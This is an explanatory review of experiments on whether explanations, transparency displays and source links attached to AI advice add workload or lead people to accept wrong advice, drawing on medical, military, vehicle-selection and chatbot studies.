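# The Costs of Over-Explaining: Information Overload and Overreliance on AI Advice

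## What is the cost of an explanation, and how is it measured?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program estimates whether a skin lesion is cancerous, or how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and a doctor or judge then decides what to do. Developers often add information to the advice, such as the reasons behind it, the system's confidence, or a warning about its limits. They hope this will help people follow the advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Researchers in computing, psychology and medicine have run many experiments to test this, with mixed results.

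In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what colleagues had prescribed, the doses an AI suggested, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation of which patient measurements had most influenced the suggestion.

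The explanation could have two drawbacks for the doctor. Reading it takes time and attention that could go to the patient's chart, whether or not the AI is right. It may also make a dose look better supported than it is, so that the doctor accepts a suggestion she would otherwise have questioned. This does harm only when the AI is wrong.

Neither cost showed up in this experiment. Doctors took 79 seconds per case with the AI's doses alone and 83 seconds with the explanation added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with doctors who had no advice, those who saw the AI's doses shifted their fluid prescriptions by 90 millilitres an hour on average, and those who also saw the explanation by 85. The explanation was thin, though, and several doctors commented that its factors made little physiological sense. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis, so the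 researchers could measure how much the AI's advice changed prescriptions but not whether it made them worse.

### Terms

An *explanation* is any supporting reason or detail that comes with an AI's advice, such as a paragraph in which a chatbot justifies its answer, whether or not it reflects how the system reached that advice. In a *prediction-only* condition, people see the AI's answer with no explanation or confidence figure. *Transparency* is broader than explanation and means how much an automated system shows of what it is doing, why, what it expects to happen and how sure it is. An *uncertainty display* is a number, range, picture or phrase that shows the user how likely the advice is to be wrong.

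*Workload* is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, physiological signs, or performance on a second task done at the same time. *Verification cost* is the time and effort needed to check whether advice is right. An explanation adds reading but can still lower the verification cost, for instance by pointing a doctor to the one blood result that settles the matter. *Cognitive forcing* deliberately adds effort by making people think before they can see or accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. To *override* is to dismiss an alert or go against advice. *Alert fatigue* occurs when people respond less to warnings as they become numerous, repetitive or uninformative.

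*Reliance* means acting on the AI's advice, which is different from saying that one trusts it. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, not a general readiness to accept it. *Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability, both overall and case by case. A person can be well calibrated overall but not case by case, for example by knowing that a system errs a quarter of the time but doubting it in the wrong cases.

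### The usual experiment

In most experiments on overreliance, researchers choose tasks with known answers, set the AI to be wrong on a fixed share of them, and randomly assign people to groups that see different amounts of information alongside the advice. If one group accepts more of the wrong advice than another, the difference in information is the likely cause.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 400 people recruited online. Participants answered hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, then read advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. For each logic question, the researchers prepared both right and wrong advice and gave them out equally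 often, so the model's true accuracy did not affect the result.

The choice of error rate affects what an experiment can show. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of ten datasets, reports that in a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%. Participants could hardly do better than accept all of the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Other researchers have since picked tasks on which the AI and the participants are about equally accurate.

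What the comparison group sees also matters. In Bo and colleagues' study, the control group received the model's answer with an explanation, and the researchers tested changes to that combination. In other experiments, the "no explanation" group still sees a confidence score. Neither kind of control group sees the prediction alone, so a finding of "no difference from control" can mean that two kinds of extra information did equally well.

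*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Simulation can sometimes be useful. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors worked in a mock ward with a mannequin. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, giving each doctor four safe ones and two with dangerously extreme doses, which avoided the need to know the best dose. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which is good discrimination. But the errors were large and every doctor saw explanations, so the study doesn't show what the explanations contributed.

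Attention is easier to record than persuasion, but it is harder to interpret because a long reading time may mean careful checking or confusion. Researchers can time each case, or divide the time a person spends on the advice by the time spent on the original question, as Bo and colleagues did. Eye-tracking gives more detail. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues analysed the gaze of 19 doctors in the mock ward. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704 when it was safe), but almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation. Their eyes rested on each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, and the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

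### Two ways to count overreliance

The simplest measure of overreliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's when the AI is wrong. The other common measure is how often people switch answers when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, which requires recording their answer before they see the advice.

The rates differ because people make mistakes of their own. Suppose a doctor already thinks a harmless mole is cancerous, and the AI then gives the same wrong diagnosis. Her final answer agrees with the wrong advice, but the AI may have had no effect on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from such a case. The switching measure leaves the case out, so it can't detect that the advice might have stopped her from thinking again.

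The same behaviour can produce very different overreliance rates, depending on the formula. In an invented example, a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is wrong on 25 of them. On 10 of the 25, her first answer is also wrong, and she keeps it. On the other 15, her first answer is right, but she switches to the AI's answer on 5. If overreliance is measured by how often her final answer agrees with the AI's wrong answer, her rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%. If it is measured by how often she switches from a right answer to a wrong one, her rate is 5 out of 15, or 33%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the 5 harmful switches by all cases of initial disagreement, including those in which the AI was right. If she initially disagreed with the AI on 25 cases in which it was right, her rate is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%.

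Papers also differ on what counts as overreliance when a question has more than two options. Bo and colleagues include a switch from one wrong answer to another, whereas von Felten and colleagues require the first answer to have been right.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the situation under study. Bo and colleagues did this because people who see the advice along with the question have less reason to engage with it, which can inflate overreliance. They also concede that answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Many people outside the laboratory don't answer first and may go to the AI before they have formed a view. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) notes that there is then no initial decision to compare with. Switching rates may therefore come from people who think harder than ordinary users do.

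### Discrimination and d′

Users can avoid overreliance by rejecting all advice, so an assessment must also measure how much right advice they accept. Suppose again that an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 75 and wrong on 25. Users who see only its predictions accept 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With interface A, which adds fluent reasons, users accept 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong. With interface B, which adds a detail they can check, users accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong.

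| Condition | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Correct final decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 52.5 | 12.5 | 65 | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Interface A | 60 | 15 | 70 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Interface B | 60 | 10 | 75 | 1.10 | −0.29 |

The counts include half cases because they are averages over many users. Interface A increases the number of accepted errors from 12.5 to 15, but final decisions still improve because the AI is usually right and people follow it more often. Users of A accept 7.5 more pieces of correct advice and 2.5 more errors, so A does more harm than good if accepting an error is more than three times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, which could easily be the case in a hospital. Interface B avoids this tradeoff because its users accept more correct advice and fewer errors.

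The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from background noise. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating right advice as the signal. Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.52, 80% gives 0.84, 60% gives 0.25 and 40% gives −0.25. For prediction-only users d′ is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. For interface A it is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, and for B it is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.10 before rounding. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however much or little she accepts. The companion measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], captures general readiness to accept, and more negative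 values mean greater readiness. Interface A mostly moved c. Interface B left c almost where it was and doubled d′.

d′ also depends on which cases are counted. The table counts all 100, whereas Berger and colleagues count only those in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. Suppose the person in the earlier example used interface A, already agreed with the AI on 50 of the 75 cases in which it was right, and switched to its answer on 10 of the other 25. Her d′ is 0.59 over all cases but only about 0.18 over the disagreements, where she accepts 40% of right advice and 33% of wrong advice. Most of her apparent skill at judging the AI therefore came from her own knowledge of the task.

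Observed d′ values are also low on this stricter basis. Across the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, a d′ of roughly 0.4. In the control group of Bo and colleagues, the LSAT rates were 66% and 56%, a d′ of about 0.26. Those participants took the AI's advice much more often but were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

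Guo and colleagues object to treating every accepted error as a failure. If a person knows that the AI is usually better than she is and has no way of spotting its mistakes, following it is sensible even on the occasions when it turns out wrong. They therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall in two:

- Reliance loss is (R − Rₘ)/Δ. R is the ideal decision-maker's score, and Rₘ is the best score anyone could reach while accepting advice as often as the real participants did.
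- Discrimination loss is (Rₘ − B)/Δ, where B is the participants' actual score. It comes from accepting the advice in the wrong cases.

Δ is the amount by which R exceeds the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the human. Guo and colleagues applied this to LSAT data from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They found that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, so advising participants to trust the AI less would have recovered almost none of it.

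### Why ratings of trust are not enough

Asking people how far they trust a system would be much easier, and their answers are somewhat informative. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measurement scales, describes a three-item trust questionnaire whose scores changed with the system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. But people's intentions can differ from their actions. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, although ratings mostly tracked reliance across the experiments. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained about the AI's invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily.

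Doctors' ratings of explanations also failed to predict their behavior. In the sepsis experiment, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. In the eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how much attention they gave them.

Reliance also doesn't prove trust, since people may follow a system they distrust because they have no alternative. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating dependence on a system as a sign that it deserves trust. Even an honest and accurate trust score would be a single number for the whole system, so users of interfaces A and B could give identical scores even if one group accepted five more errors per hundred cases.

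## Does extra detail slow people down and add to their workload?

An explanation gives users more to read, but it may also save them a calculation or comparison. Much of the evidence comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. In these experiments, volunteers direct drones, supervise robots or run simulated power stations. Most of the experiments found that more transparency added no measurable workload. In a few, people given more detail were slower or noticed fewer errors.

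### Working memory and overload

Extra detail could slow people down and add to their workload because working memory, the short-term store they use while reasoning, holds only a little at once. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, and later estimates are often nearer four. John Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) began a line of research, now called cognitive load theory, on how this limit affects learning. The theory distinguishes the difficulty of the task itself from the extra effort that a poor presentation causes. If the fuel consumption figures for two vehicles are in opposite corners of a screen, the reader has to remember one while looking for the other. A chart that puts them side by side can reduce the reader's effort even if it also adds new information, so the theory doesn't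 predict that more detail always means more effort.

A bolder claim is that decisions improve as people get more information, up to a point, and then get worse, forming an upside-down U on a graph. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) predicted this pattern for the reasons an automated system gives in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a study for the US Army. They compared it to the way people perform under stress, and cited an experiment published in 1908 by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who trained mice to choose the brighter of two boxes by shocking them for mistakes. When the boxes looked similar, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. Because the experiment tested punishment and learning in mice, it offers only an analogy for people reading explanations.

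Experiments on shoppers address this question more directly. In 1974, Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn reported that people who got more information about competing brands felt better about their choices but chose less well. Critics, including J. Edward Russo, reanalyzed the data and argued that more information had actually helped. One problem was that some shoppers had more brands to choose from, which made them less likely to pick the best one by luck. In 1984, Jacoby concluded that information can overload people, but that they usually stop reading before it does. Users of an AI can often stop reading too, which may be one reason explanations slowed the doctors in the sepsis experiment so little.

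The upside-down U therefore had weak support before anyone applied it to AI advice. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), the management theorist Russell Ackoff argued instead that managers suffer less from a lack of relevant information than from an excess of irrelevant information. On that view, the effect of extra detail depends on whether it bears on the decision, and a short but useless explanation could do more harm than a long and useful one.

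### A model of transparency, and how it becomes a screen

Many researchers who vary transparency use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An agent here is an automated system that pursues a goal with some independence. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around her. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Chen's model has three matching levels of information about the agent.

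van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, describe how researchers turned these levels into symbols for a robot that travels with a squad of soldiers:

| Level | What the user learns | Example on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and trying to do | A battery symbol for its remaining power, and a number marking a waypoint on the map |
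| 2 | Why it is doing this | A clock symbol, meaning that time is its priority |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | A red box beside the clock for an expected delay, and a pale red border around an event for uncertainty |

About half of the 17 experiments used this model. In all of them, researchers increased transparency by adding information to a sparser screen, so a level 3 screen usually also contains everything from levels 1 and 2. If people do worse at level 3, it's therefore hard to tell whether there is too much on the screen in total or whether forecasts are harder to use than reasons. Even the sparsest screen sometimes shows more than a prediction. In some drone experiments, the "low transparency" group also sees how the program weighed the different factors.

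### What the reviews found

van de Merwe and colleagues grouped the experiments by what people had to do. In six of them, participants answered proposals, for example by accepting or rejecting a program's plan for keeping aircraft apart. None of these experiments found that transparency changed workload, and in three of them people became better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. In another five, participants supervised an automated system and stepped in when necessary. Here more transparency mostly went with better performance and with workload that stayed the same or fell. In the remaining six, participants only watched a system, such as a self-driving car, and the results were too sparse and mixed to support a conclusion.

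The evidence on speed was less consistent. Among the experiments with proposals, people given more transparency responded more slowly in one, faster in two, and at about the same speed in another.

These findings are encouraging, but they don't establish that transparency adds no time or workload. The experiments reported their statistics too differently to be combined into an average effect, so the review mostly counts which experiments found a difference. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a small experiment can easily miss a moderate increase in workload. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task.

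Two experiments in the review did find extra effort. In one, when the display showed more symbols, people monitoring the soldiers' robot rested their eyes on it for longer at a time, which usually means more mental processing. In the other, by Guznov and colleagues, people supervised a robot navigating a course, and those given more transparency reported higher workload, mostly on a question about physical demand. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

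Tove Helldin's experiments show that such costs can come with benefits. In *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (2014), Helldin and colleagues asked fighter pilots to classify objects from sensor data. Some displays added a program's suggested answer, and the fullest also charted the sensor values behind the suggestion, including their uncertainty. Pilots took longer with a suggestion than without one, whether or not they also saw the charts. With the fullest display, they reported slightly higher workload but made the most correct decisions. In a 2013 driving simulator experiment, Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers an automated car's confidence in its ability to keep driving through snow. These drivers spent more time looking away from the road but took over faster when they needed to, so the display apparently reduced the work of watching the car.

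Meta-analyses haven't settled the matter. Later researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) as evidence that transparency can improve how accurately people use automation. *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. An average may not be very informative anyway, because the tasks and displays differ so much.

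### An experiment in which more detail saved time

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), from a group at the University of Western Australia, provides one of the clearest examples of transparency saving effort. In the study, 193 people, mostly students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, how easily others could discover it, and fuel use. The importance of these scores varied by mission, and hazards along the route, such as thunderstorms, could raise or lower the scores. A program called the Recommender suggested one vehicle, but it sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect. Participants had to judge whether its information was accurate as well as choose a vehicle.

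All participants saw bar charts of the Recommender's final scores. Half saw a more transparent version that also showed each vehicle's original score, a symbol for every hazard the Recommender considered, and the amount it had added or subtracted. This group took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 18.0 for the other group. They also rated their workload lower, at 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6.

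The additional numbers probably saved time because they made the Recommender's calculations easier to check. Suppose a vehicle's travel time is 30 minutes and a storm adds 14, but the Recommender adds only 10. With the simpler chart, a participant sees only the final score of 40, so she has to find the original 30 on the map, add 14, and notice that the total should be 44. With the fuller chart, she sees "10" beside the storm symbol and only has to compare it with the 14 on the map.

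The benefit was mostly limited to correct advice. When the advice was correct, people with the fuller chart both accepted it and judged its information correctly 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those with the simpler chart. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice. When the Recommender was 90% reliable, people with either chart rejected only about two-thirds of its wrong suggestions. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that participants had stopped checking closely because the Recommender was usually right.

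Gegoff and colleagues suggested that their participants were faster because the display used symbols and charts, whereas many earlier experiments had used text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, since both groups saw charts and neither got the same information as text. Other experiments don't show a clear pattern. Guznov and colleagues' participants seemed to find the extra text tiring, but in Wright and colleagues' army study, a written reason did not measurably raise workload. People looked for longer at the symbols on the soldiers' robot display. A proper test would give the same information to one group as text and to another as graphics.

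*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the same group's experiments with the vehicle task, including two new ones. On average, people with more transparency made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, because they accepted more of the right advice. They didn't reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general. The group found similar savings in time and workload in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which also varied whether people saw the program's confidence. In another of its experiments, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, a 12-second limit made people less accurate even with the fuller display.

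These savings may require practice. In their second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues trained all participants on the displays, then gave each person three blocks of missions, with the transparency conditions in different orders. In the first block, people with the fuller display were no faster than those with the sparser one, but in the last block they were faster. Someone who consults an unfamiliar AI system once or twice might put effort into learning to read its explanations without using them often enough to benefit.

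### Can a detailed explanation bring complacency back?

In research on automation, complacency means accepting what a system does without checking it enough. Wright and colleagues tested whether giving reasons reduces complacency and whether too much detail brings it back. In their first experiment, 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats. A program called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes to avoid possible dangers, and six of them were wrong. Participants could spot the mistakes by reading messages from their commander, such as a report that a danger had cleared.

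One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestions. A second also saw a reason for each suggestion. A third saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information behind it, such as one, four or six hours. The table gives each group's average results, with higher ratings meaning more time pressure or frustration.

| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time (seconds) | Time pressure rating | Frustration rating |
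|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 55.5 | 49.3 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 61.8 | 48.5 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.7 | 8.1 | 45.8 | 34.0 |

People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when they saw a reason, but the number rose again when they also saw how old the information was. This matches the predicted upside-down U. Overall accuracy followed the same pattern, but the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was small enough to be due to chance.

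It is less clear that overload caused the increase. If the third group had been overloaded, they should have reported more effort or taken longer. But neither overall workload nor decision time differed significantly between the groups, and measurements of pupil size and gaze, available for 36 participants, didn't show a difference either. The third group reported less time pressure and frustration than the second, although these differences are uncertain because the researchers made many comparisons.

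Wright and colleagues offered two explanations for what went wrong. In the army report, they stressed that the age of the information was ambiguous. A four-hour-old report of a danger may or may not still be true, so knowing its age doesn't tell people whether to change course. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper on participants' eye movements, concluded that people given the most detail were probably overwhelmed by the amount or type of information, while people given no reasons were probably complacent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the only difference between the second and third groups' screens was a piece of added information that was both extra and ambiguous.

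Their second experiment gives some reason to doubt that the amount of information alone was the problem. This time, participants also received information about the alternative route. Showing them RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted, although the ambiguous information again seemed to go with worse performance and quicker decisions. The researchers concluded that giving people more information about their surroundings could offset some of the harm from RoboLeader's explanations. If the problem had only been too much to read, the extra information should have made it worse.

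### Seeing how a model works can hide its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four larger experiments on the same question. A total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a pricing model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its size, by a fixed amount and added the results. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments, and those using the model almost always saw the same predictions. Some people could see the formula, including the $350,000 it added for every bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers also varied whether the formula used two features or eight.

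The model priced one unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because of the high value it put on bathrooms. People who could see the formula had enough information to work out why, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels and got the same result. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to follow the model more closely, but those who saw the simple formula did not follow it more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's prediction.

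The researchers suspected that people were so occupied by the formula that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. To test this, they showed some participants in their fourth experiment a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula made smaller corrections than those who didn't when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when the message appeared. The formula also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, in which people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned about the model. Looking at each apartment on its own first may have made them more likely to notice its peculiarities.

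Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this information overload, but the evidence is indirect. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which added just a few numbers to the screen. These seem unlikely to exhaust anyone's working memory. Perhaps people noticed the bathrooms but thought the formula justified the high price. The red message could have helped then too, by giving them a reason to doubt the calculation. The strongest evidence for overload comes from the first two experiments, in which people who saw the eight-feature formula made the least accurate price estimates even for ordinary apartments. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

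Whatever the reason, these experiments show that an explanation can make people worse at catching errors. The researchers didn't measure workload, so we don't know whether the formula also made the task feel harder.

### What decides the cost

The amount of detail matters, but on its own it is a poor guide to how an explanation will affect people. In the vehicle experiment, participants with the most detailed charts were the fastest. The red message about bathrooms also added text, but it helped because it pointed to the fact that mattered for that apartment, whereas the formula was the same for every apartment. An explanation that changes with the case can direct attention to what is unusual about it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents, similarly recommends that developers choose what to show according to the field, the task and the user.

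The effect of extra detail also depends on where it appears. van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, operators got information about each automated component, partly through labels beside that component on their normal displays. They found the task less complex and responded faster to problems. In the third, a single automated system ran the whole plant, and operators followed its activities on separate screens. They reported no change in workload but detected fewer problems and checked the plant less. The separate screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant, although the different kind of automation could also have contributed.

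Detail is less of a burden when it replaces work the user would otherwise do. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by giving 142 students the vehicle task both with and without recommendations. Some students saw no extra charts, while others saw charts with the hazards' effects on each vehicle already calculated. Overall, students with more of this information decided faster and reported lower workload. They completed half of the missions without a recommendation, so the charts were useful not only for justifying advice but also for sparing students part of the calculation. But the charts made decisions significantly more accurate only when students also had a recommendation, and having one made students worse at noticing mistakes in the charts.

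That last result suggests that saving people work can be risky, because some of that work may be checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes (2023)* found that more transparency led people to decide faster and verify the automation less. When a mission was riskier, they verified more and reported higher workload, but also rejected more of the wrong advice. A faster decision may therefore mean either that the explanation made checking easier or that the user didn't check. Researchers can't tell which from decision times and workload ratings, but they can by measuring how much wrong advice people accept.

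## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong advice?

Explanations usually lead people to accept more wrong advice, though the increase tends to be modest. In most experiments on this question, people who saw an explanation accepted more of the AI's advice, including some wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected. They often accepted at least as much extra correct advice, so their decisions could improve even if they became no better at spotting mistakes. In some experiments, overreliance did not measurably increase.

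### An early test with evenly matched people and AI

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations helped people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of these results and concluded that in every case, as in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI would have done better alone. Even a bad explanation could therefore have improved people's decisions by making them agree with the AI more often.

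Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. Guo and colleagues later used these LSAT answers in their analysis of reliance and discrimination. About 100 people took part in each condition. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For LSAT questions, it was a short written argument.

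Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. Since the comparison group saw the AI's confidence, the experiment doesn't show how explanations compare with a prediction alone.

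On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested that this was because most people could recognize the AI's mistakes by themselves. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious AI errors could have taught them to be wary. Participants in this task were also the most likely to say they had ignored the AI. But the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT, so a few unusual items could also account for the difference between tasks.

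To test whether better explanations would help, the researchers replaced the automatically highlighted words in some reviews with phrases that one of them had picked by hand. This didn't significantly improve accuracy either. They also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which added the case for the other answer when the AI was less confident than usual. This was sensible because seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the less confident half. People did agree with the AI less often in these cases, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 less confident reviews, so being more cautious about all of them could cause as many mistakes as it prevented.

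Participants still liked the better explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw hand-picked adaptive explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence.

### Answers from a chatbot

People now encounter explanations more often in chatbot answers than as highlighted words. These answers typically include a paragraph of supporting detail, whether or not the user asked for it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that paragraph on 308 people.

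Participants answered yes-or-no and two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance with real chatbots and made half of the answers wrong. They got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct. Each participant saw every type of response: right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

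| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

When answers came without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. The 4.6-point increase is small for an experiment of this size and, on its own, could be due to chance. But explanations also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points when sources were present, which makes a real effect more likely.

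The d′ values, calculated from the acceptance rates, are negative in the first two rows because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This resulted from how Kim and colleagues picked the questions. They wanted people to need the model's help, so they kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more plausible. Explanations raised d′ slightly when there were no sources and lowered it slightly when there were. In both cases, they mainly made people more willing to accept the model's answer, right or wrong.

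When the answer was wrong and had no sources, adding an explanation also reduced the share of participants who said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. It raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. With a real chatbot, a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways to uncover a mistake, so explanations could do additional harm that a single-response experiment can't measure.

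However, the design may have exaggerated the effect of explanations. Every participant saw some answers with an explanation and some without, so the answers without one may have looked suspicious by comparison. In their comments, 28 people said they had gone against the model when it gave no explanation. People who had seen only unexplained answers might have trusted them more.

An explanation can make people accept more errors while adding little to the time they spend. When the answer was right and came without sources, participants spent 1.08 minutes on a question with the explanation and 1.05 minutes without it.

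### Sources and visible contradictions

When answers came without an explanation, adding three links to sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The links helped people better tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations did not reliably do.

The sources probably helped because people could use them to check the answer. When the model was wrong, people who clicked on a link were correct 37% of the time and took about twice as long as those who had links but didn't click, who were correct 24% of the time. Since participants chose whether to click, some of this difference may be due to the kind of people who check sources. Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a link. Some participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. That could be dangerous if the links are bad, though the links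 in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Explanations partly undid the benefit of sources. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 68% of the time with sources alone and 77% of the time with sources and an explanation. Whether to show both depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, where it was right half the time, people gave slightly more correct answers with sources alone (52.6%) than with both (51.5%). If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, adding the explanation would increase correct answers only if the model was right more than about 57% of the time, and people would still accept more of its mistakes.

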